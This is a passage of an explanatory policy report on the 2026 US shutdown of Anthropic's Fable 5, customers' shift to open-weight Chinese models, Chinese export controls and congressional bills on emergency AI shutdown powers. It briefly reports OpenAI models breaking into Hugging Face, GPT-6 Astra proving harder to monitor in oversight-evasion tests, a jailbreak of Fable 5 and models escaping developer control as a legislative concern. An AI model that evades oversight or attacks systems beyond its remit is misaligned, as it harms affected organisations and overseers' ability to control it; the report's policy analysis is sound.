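The figures so far cannot show how much the restrictions changed adoption, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The outage was short, Anthropic's older models kept working, and the market was growing so fast that a company could lose many customers and still report a gain. Prices, competitors and the models themselves also changed within weeks of the shutdown.

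A better test would compare foreign and American businesses that had spent similar amounts on Anthropic's models before June. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days and faced the same prices and data rules when it came back. But the order named only foreigners, so foreign businesses had more reason to fear another one. If the two groups' spending had grown at the same rate in the spring and then diverged, the gap would be a reasonable estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost to that extra fear. Handley and Limão's tariff study used a version of this method, which economists call difference-in-differences.

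Suppose that American customers' spending rose by 30% between May and September, while similar foreign customers' spending rose by 22%. The eight-point gap would be the starting estimate of the effect. A researcher would then have to rule out other causes that affected only the foreign group, such as a change in exchange rates or longer August holidays in Europe. One check would be whether the same foreign firms' spending on ordinary cloud storage had also lagged behind that of American firms. If American firms had become more cautious too, the true effect would be larger than eight points, because the comparison measures only the difference between the groups.

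Anthropic has the data for this test, and so do the cloud companies that sell its models around the world. Ramp could not run the test with only American customers, but it could help explain the weak demand for Fable 5. Its token-tracking tool records each firm's daily use. If Ramp also knew which firms have promised their clients not to let a supplier store data, it could compare them with similar firms that have not. Both groups faced the same price and the same risk of another shutdown, so a large gap in their use of Fable 5 would suggest that the retention rule reduced demand.

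## What did customers and other countries do to depend less on US models?

After June 2026, many companies drew up plans for losing access to a model, and a growing share of AI work went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The shift to open-weight models had begun months before the Fable 5 shutdown, and was driven more by price than by fear of another shutdown. Founders and lawyers in India called for domestic alternatives, but few countries can afford to build models as good as the best American ones. Access to Chinese models also became less certain in October, when Beijing proposed export controls on the strongest ones.

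### What advisers recommended and what companies did

In *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* (2026), the technology advisory firm Gartner told chief information officers to pay for backup models immediately and redesign their systems so that they could switch models in a crisis. It also warned that going back to an older model from the same supplier is rarely enough for critical work. The events of June hardly tested that warning, because Fable 5 was too new for any company to have built critical work on it.

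In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, head of security at the password-manager company Dashlane, also recommended systems that let a company swap one model for another. Companies usually do this by putting a layer of software between their own programs and the models. The hospital program that drafts letters would send each request to that layer, which would pass it to the chosen model. The hospital could then switch models by changing a setting, although someone would still have to check that the letters were as good as before.

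Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that companies should buy models from several regions, run some open-weight models themselves and negotiate contract clauses that cover geopolitical disruption. Such a clause could give a customer a refund or let it end the contract early, but it could not keep the model running, because a contract cannot require an American company to violate an export order.

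There is much less evidence that companies followed this advice, though there are reports of planning and of interest in open-source models. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, told IT Brew that many people were now planning better than they ever had. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the AI music startup Stems Labs, told the news agency AFP that losing Fable 5 was pivotal in convincing him to consider open-source models.

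The clearest sign that customers use swappable models is the growth of OpenRouter, an American service that offers models from many developers through a single API. Customers can change models by editing a name in the request. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) found that OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later. This growth is weak evidence of how many customers were preparing for another government order, because most of that period came before the shutdown and people were using far more AI everywhere.

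### Why a second American supplier is only partial protection

Many American businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having two suppliers helps if one has a technical failure, raises its prices or has a dispute with the government. On the night of June 12, a company with both accounts could have moved its work to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

It helps much less if officials are worried about a capability that several companies are developing. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government was approving OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6. Leading American developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, and all of them answer to the same Commerce Department, so officials' concern about one company's model can quickly extend to a competitor's. A law firm concludes in an article published by Mondaq (2026) that businesses abroad risk losing the most advanced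 American tools in general.

Foreign customers may be more exposed to a future order. The same article reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only them, and a firm in Toronto would lose a model that its competitor in Chicago kept.

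In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the company IO, said that many businesses now rely on models from a handful of providers. He said firms have rarely tested this dependence because they had little reason to.

An open-weight model gives better protection, though how much depends on where it runs. Only a company that runs the model on its own machines needs nobody's continuing permission. The largest open-weight models have more than two trillion parameters (another word for weights), which fill about two terabytes of memory at one byte each, so they need specialised servers that most companies do not own. Many customers therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. That company could also receive a government order, but other hosts, including some outside the United States, have the same weights, so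 the customer can move without changing models.

### Where the traffic went

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, and several outlets have used this data to measure the shift towards Chinese models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* covers early 2026. *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*, by the Japanese technology journalist 一色 (2026), gives a figure for late June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) has data for November, which was used to calculate the last share in the table. The outlets may not have counted in exactly the same way.

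| Period | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 11% | The Decoder |
| Weeks from February 8, 2026 | Over 30%, at times 46% | The Decoder |
| Last week of June | 48% | 一色 |
| July | Nearly two thirds | JDN |
| Week to November 22 | 53% | Yicai Global |

According to JDN, Chinese models overtook American ones around March 19, almost three months before Lutnick's order, and stayed ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April and became the most used developer on the platform in June.

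The restrictions may have driven customers away and caused the July jump, but there are other possible explanations. One is that Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, released its strong open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June. The shares also move a lot without any government action. In the week to November 22, Chinese models' traffic fell by 6.7% while total traffic rose by 8.2%, which implies that their share dropped from about 61% to 53%. Swings of that size would make it hard to isolate the effect of an 18-day shutdown.

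American companies were part of the shift. 一色 reports that they sent 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July, and 63% in the first week of that month. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

This doesn't mean that Chinese models do most of America's AI work. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices. But OpenRouter's data don't include downloaded models that companies run on their own machines, so actual use of Chinese models could be higher than the data suggest.

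Ramp's payment data, which cover a broader group of American businesses, show a smaller shift. In July, 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI used a model-serving platform, where companies typically rent open-weight models. That was up only 0.2 percentage points from June. Companies buying AI for the first time still chose American developers. Ramp found that the heaviest spenders were increasingly paying for open-weight models, but this had not yet meaningfully affected spending with OpenAI and Anthropic.

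### How much of the shift comes from price?

The price difference could explain much of the shift away from US models. In August, sending a model a million tokens and getting a million back cost $60 for Fable 5, $35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $18 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and $5.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 一色. The cheaper models were also good. Kimi K3 led one ranking of coding ability but came fourth on a broader index, behind Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol.

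The companies that switched mostly cited cost. Lindy, an American startup that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and a Kimi model the defaults for its engineers and halved its AI costs, according to OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026). Harpreet Arora, who works on AI agents at the cloud company Vercel, said customers had begun using the cheapest capable model for tasks that don't need the best one.

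Some well-known users of Chinese models chose them before June. In 2025, Airbnb launched a customer-service agent that used Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The coding platform Cursor released a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in March 2026. Also in March, *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a research paper from a US congressional commission on China, attributed the worldwide spread of Chinese AI to open weights and low prices.

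Uren reports that when congressional investigators later asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, how they choose models, all three named performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. Airbnb said that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", since a company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data. None of the three named the risk of a government order, but it may have influenced them anyway, since a company can want flexibility partly so that no supplier can cut it off.

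Token counts also exaggerate how much business American developers have lost. OhmyNews calculates that Anthropic handled only 12–13% of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of customers' spending on the platform, so its tokens cost about seven times as much, on average, as everyone else's. Customers apparently still paid for Claude when they thought a task needed it, and used cheap models for less important work that required many tokens.

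The order of events and the companies' own explanations both suggest that price started the shift and was the main reason it continued. AFP likewise found that open models were already benefiting from the rising cost of closed ones when the restrictions gave customers another reason to consider them. The restrictions probably added little to the shift, though they may have been decisive for a founder like Mengad.

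### The House chairs' warning

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models was becoming a national security problem. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

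The chairs argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. In March, for example, Cursor presented a model as its own, and within 24 hours a developer found Kimi's name in the software's traffic. One of Cursor's founders admitted that the company should have disclosed its use of Kimi from the start.

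The comparison with Huawei is weaker on how hard removal would be. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removing the models later could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the chairs themselves estimate that replacing a model takes months of work. It doesn't involve removing equipment from masts, and a company with software for swapping models could move much faster.

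Uren, a security writer, also finds the report "a bit handwavy" about what Chinese models might do to the companies that run them. The chairs say that ordinary evaluations might not detect problems, which is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats all output from these models as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American developers cannot compete on price. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the related argument that China can give the weights away and profit from selling the technology that customers need around them.

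The chairs' twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and having companies list the AI components in their products. The chairs also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, using public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

These proposals would create a new access risk for companies that had turned to Chinese models. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It also had another reason, since SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models. Still, any company that sells to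 the federal government now has to consider that Washington might restrict the Chinese models it falls back on, as well as the American models it prefers.

An American open-weight model would avoid both problems, and more are becoming available. Amazon released one, Ergo, on December 1. It completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo is therefore a plausible fallback for routine programming, but customers who choose on quality alone still have reason to pick a Chinese model.

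### Do restrictions push people towards less safe models?

Critics of the June restrictions argue that limiting closed models can increase the danger from AI by moving users to open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or recall. The House chairs write that users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Even the House committees, which want less use of Chinese models, have accepted part of this argument. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee said in a statement that the committees were examining whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

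A Chinese model reportedly played a part in at least one serious attack. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source tool for AI-assisted break-ins, developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

How switching to Chinese models affects security depends on who switches. If an online shop moves its customer service from Claude to Qwen, no attacker gains anything. Such a switch affects security indirectly, because American developers earn less, more programmers learn to build on Chinese models, and defenders may get less practice with the strongest tools. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports a fear that the United States is holding back the companies that would build its defences.

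Criminals, by contrast, can use an open-weight model that is good enough for an attack whether or not Fable 5 is on sale. In that case, the restriction has not caused the danger, but it has done little to prevent it and has harmed honest customers.

The main reply is that open models are not yet good enough for the worst attacks. The Decoder reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the gap between Chinese and American models at six to nine months, and that CAISI estimated in May that it was about eight months. While the gap lasts, restricting a closed model keeps its most dangerous capabilities from most people.

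The gap seems to be smaller in computer security. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House chairs conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in this field. However, five months is not much less than six, and the developer compared Zhipu's model with April's best model, not September's.

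The value of a few months' lead depends on whether defenders can use it to find and fix flaws. Project Glasswing was designed for this, but the June 12 order cut off the partners' access to Mythos 5 too. They lost at least two weeks, which is about a tenth of a five-month lead.

The substitution argument is therefore strongest when open models can already do what is being restricted, as Anthropic said of the results of Amazon's jailbreak. It is weakest when a new capability is released only to defenders, if they act quickly.

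### Can other countries build their own?

In India, the shutdown strengthened an existing campaign for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can develop or run without foreign permission. Ashish Tandon, the founder of Indusface, told Business Standard that sovereign AI had gone from a long-term ambition to a "near-term resilience policy". He said critical sectors should never run on borrowed technology without an Indian fallback. Mozammil Ahmad, a lawyer at the Delhi High Court, argued that if the US and China both restrict their best models, customers may start to value reliable access as much as performance, and a relatively neutral country could profit by offering it.

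Governments had begun paying for domestic AI well before the June 2026 shutdown. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of about ₹10,372 crore (then roughly $1.25 billion). Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France. The shutdown gave these governments a better argument for spending the money.

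These sums are small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. If training a leading model costs $300 million, the Indian mission's entire five-year budget would pay for about four, and it also has to cover startups, data and worker training. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 averaged about $1.3 billion a week, slightly more than the mission's budget for all five years.

Europe has more money and an established developer, the French company Mistral, but few customers so far. JDN calculates that Mistral's models accounted for only 0.6% of OpenRouter's traffic over twelve months and never reached the monthly top five. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. A European company that downloads it has a fallback that neither the US nor the Chinese government can withdraw. As a fallback, the model only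 has to be good enough to keep the company running, which is much easier than outperforming Claude.

A government that wants its hospitals and tax offices to keep working through another shutdown could likewise run an existing open-weight model in its own data centres. It would have to pay for computers and staff, but not for training a frontier model. Vallianeth suggests small language models, which are even cheaper to run and can handle narrow tasks well.

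Countries that host models domestically still depend on the US for the best chips to run them. American companies supply these chips, and the US government has controlled their export for years. A country can keep using the chips it already has, but it may need an American licence to expand its data centres.

### China is tightening control too

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, including open ones. The officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences, according to the report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

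On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a formal proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson justified the AI controls by saying that malicious users might use the models to attack critical infrastructure, much the same concern that American officials had raised in June.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the parameter threshold. "Important data" is a broad legal category for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. *How China's proposed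 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) instead lists the data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control. On that reading, a model above the parameter threshold would need a licence regardless of its training data.

China's draft is close to the reverse of Lutnick's June order, which stopped foreigners from using two models over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through APIs. China would instead control the transfer of the technology, including the installation of a covered model on servers abroad. A foreign customer could therefore keep sending questions, and its data, to a Chinese company's service. But it might have more trouble running the next model at home, as companies and governments worried about American orders want to do.

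The draft's exceptions would soften this considerably. It does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could receive licences automatically. Beijing therefore does not seem to want to end open releases, which have won Chinese developers many of their foreign customers. However, exporters would still need a licence, and the government could later start reviewing applications instead of approving them automatically.

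Until the new list is final, an interim rule that took effect immediately requires Chinese companies to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, including by licensing them to foreigners. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". Public consultation on the draft ran until November 15.

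Chinese developers may also put more limits on their open-weight models for business reasons. Many of them are losing money, and the House chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects security concerns to have the same effect, because a government that considers Mythos-level models risky will not want its own country's models to be open. If he is right, customers could have many open-weight models to choose from, but few above a certain level of capability.

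American policy could also slow the supply of Chinese models. If the November chip rule cuts Moonshot off entirely from advanced chips in overseas data centres, the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Slower Chinese releases would give defenders more time to fix their software, but would also leave customers with older fallback models. A company that has already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever either government decides, but it cannot count on getting the successor.

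## Can access rules protect against misuse and still be predictable?

Access rules can protect against misuse and still be reasonably predictable, but no rule can remove the risk of a sudden shutdown. If a model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone thought, officials have to act before customers can prepare. A law can still specify in advance who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. By early December 2026, Congress had several bills that would do some of this but had passed none.

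### What makes a rule predictable

A customer can plan around a rule if it can estimate, before spending money, how likely it is to lose access to a model, how long the loss would last and what would keep working. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration nine related questions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Sen. Gillibrand's office. They asked what standards officials apply, who decides, and how a company can answer the evidence against it. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

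Most features that would help customers have some cost in security.

| Feature of the rule | How it helps a customer | What it can cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | Shows which models the rule covers | Developers can build just below it |
| Known decision-maker | Shows who can impose or lift a restriction | Other agencies can't act on what they learn |
| Time limit | Caps the length of an outage | It may run out before the developer has a fix |
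| Notice | Gives time to move work to a fallback model | Attackers get time to use the flaw |
| Reasons | Help the customer judge whether it could happen again | They can reveal how the jailbreak works |
| Appeal | Can correct a mistake | It can put a dangerous model back online |
| Continued service for low-risk uses | Keeps ordinary work running | Attackers can disguise their requests as ordinary work |

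Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. Officials can publish a summary of their reasons and put the details of a jailbreak in a classified annex, the format the senators suggested for the administration's reply. An appeal does little harm to security if the model stays offline until a judge or official rules.

A good threshold is harder to write. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed that threshold. The count includes later substantial modifications, so a company can't avoid the rule by training a smaller model and then building it up, though it could still stop just below the threshold.

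Better training methods weaken a threshold of this kind even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the amount halves every year. In two years it would take 5 × 10²⁵, and the rule would no longer cover it. In its June framework for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with a test of the company's revenue or research spending. It added that lawmakers might later want a threshold based on capabilities.

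A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but a developer may not know whether a model will cross it until the model is nearly finished. If the government published the exact tests, a developer could train its model to do badly on them. A regulator could instead publish the capabilities it tests for and keep the questions secret, as exam boards do with a syllabus and its exam.

The security risk of advance notice depends on who receives it. A private warning to the developer is fairly safe if the developer acts on it, but a public warning is not. If Commerce had announced on Friday, June 12, that a jailbreak would force Fable 5 offline on Monday, anyone who knew the method would have had the weekend to use it. Customers can do without advance notice more easily if a second model takes over automatically and officials quickly say when they will next review the order.

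### GPT-6 Astra and tiered access

Tiered access restricts a model's dangerous abilities instead of the whole model. OpenAI used it in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it planned to release after rating it "Critical" for cyber risk. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws in a test built around 20 serious vulnerabilities.

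OpenAI released Astra some weeks late. It had paused training new models for two weeks after its own models broke into Hugging Face in July, and then took more time to make Astra safe to launch. On September 3 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of vetted testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got the strongest cyber abilities.

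This solved the problem most customers had in June, when the limit on GPT-5.6 covered even the cheapest version. A law firm that wanted Astra to format contracts had to wait a little longer but did not need vetting, and no customer lost a service they had already built on.

Much still depended on OpenAI's judgement. The company's own policy sets the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI declined to name the testers. It said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but gave no date and no test that outsiders could check. A security firm left out of the first group therefore couldn't tell when it might get in, and had nobody independent to complain to. Officials may also have had some influence, if July reports that companies needed government approval to join Daybreak were right.

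Tiers also depend on safeguards. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. If the public version of Astra differs from the testers' version in the same way, a good enough jailbreak would give public users the testers' abilities. Tiers also help little when a model causes harm without a malicious customer, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and Axios reports that the company called this serious.

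### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had privately circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published on October 16.

| Proposal | Before release | How the government could block a model |
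|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer publishes a report on the model, and licensed private assessors check the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | The government refuses approval or blocks a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company test the model against federal standards | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release or issues an emergency order |
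| Anthropic's draft | The developer tests the model, and outside evaluators assess it periodically | The Commerce Department asks a federal court for an order |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published limits on an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, expire after 90 days, and be renewable only on a new finding. Every order would have to list the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

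The bill would also help customers when there is no emergency. The government would publish a list of the large developers the bill covers. A developer releasing a new model would have to publish the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results, according to the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing independent assessors instead of writing technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argued similarly in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. But customers can't predict much from a standard that each assessor interprets for itself. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets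 no binding federal safety standards. An essay on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, objects that the bill hardly establishes the body meant to run it.

Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original, had not formally joined the new version by December 4.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In October, Schiff argued that companies can't police themselves because they have "too much profit motive" and the collective action problem is too great, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that slows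 down for safety loses ground to one that doesn't, and licensing would address this by applying the same rule to both.

Unlike the present system, formal licensing would give applicants a decision they could challenge, but it could be slow. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology writes that a similar requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", meaning the agency needs enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. If an agency could review two models a month and developers submitted three, six models would be waiting after six months, and the next one submitted would wait three months for its review to start.

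**The SAFE AI Act.** Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are drafting this bill, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy said the bill gives companies "clear rules" and an outside check on their work, and Jacobs stressed "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

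Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim and colleagues criticise the delay because AI is advancing so fast. The delay would also be awkward for customers, because officials could halt a model before most of the rules that might help a business predict such an order were in force.

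Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

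The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model online, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. This flaw is serious but easy to fix. Critics also disliked the lack of licensing for evaluators, who would compete for developers' business and might offer the easiest audit at the lowest price.

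There is a better case for involving a court. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". Bullock noted that even people who take safety seriously might want a weaker shutdown power if they didn't trust the president to use it responsibly. Anthropic had been the target of such a power four months earlier, so its fear was reasonable as well as self-interested.

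David Sacks criticized the draft from the opposite side, saying that its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). Anthropic promised to revise the draft. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline that includes independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

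Other bills would give shutdown or review powers to different departments. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review the most powerful models before release. If Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, customers would have to keep track of more decision-makers than they do now.

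Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may get some Republican support for a bill. But President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### June 12 under four kinds of rule

The table below uses the June events to compare these approaches. Its last column covers a hypothetical case in which the jailbreak was as serious as officials said and gave the public Mythos-level skills that no other tool offered.

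| Design | Who would have lost access, and for how long | If the jailbreak had been serious |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency letter (what happened) | Everyone lost Fable 5 for 18 days and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks | New misuse would have stopped within about five hours of the letter |
| Fixed 30-day review | Nobody would have lost a working service, but the launch might have come up to 30 days later | If testers had missed the jailbreak, the review could not have stopped its use after launch |
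| Prior approval | Nobody at first, but the launch would have waited for approval, and officials might later have withdrawn it | Officials could have stopped it only if the law let them suspend an approval quickly |
| Court order | Probably nobody, on the public evidence | Misuse would have continued until a judge acted |

The emergency letter was the quickest way to protect the public, but it had no end date or conditions for lifting the controls. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would not by itself have shortened the outage, which lasted 18 days. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk might have mattered more, because it covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "assistance not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic says the jailbreak gave no such assistance.

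Commerce might have avoided that test. The July bill makes its emergency order the only way federal officials can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, so a future secretary could argue that export controls were still available.

A fixed review period before release would have delayed access to Fable 5, but customers would not have started work with the model and then lost it. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for a review, with one 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If that review had begun on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the launch would have come by July 9, or by August 8 with the extension. Customers actually had the model for three days and got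 it back on July 1, so the review could have kept them waiting longer overall.

Reviewers probably would not have found the jailbreak, since it came to light only after Fable 5 had been through thousands of hours of testing. They would have had a better chance if Amazon's researchers had been among them. A review before release therefore still needs an emergency power to back it up.

Prior approval has the same weakness and may take longer. The nearest example is GPT-5.6, which became generally available 13 days after its limited preview began. An agency that had already examined Fable 5 might have judged Amazon's report faster than officials did in June. But officials who approve models have a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for an attack that uses an approved model but will rarely notice the benefits lost during a delay.

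Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to go to court late on a Friday and show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On the evidence now public, Commerce would probably have lost, and customers would have kept access to both models. If the jailbreak had been serious and a hearing had taken until Monday, attackers could have used it all weekend.

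Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company wants a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, much as it can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. The blogger thezvi replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He thinks officials should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thought the government had done this with Fable 5 in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and preferred a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

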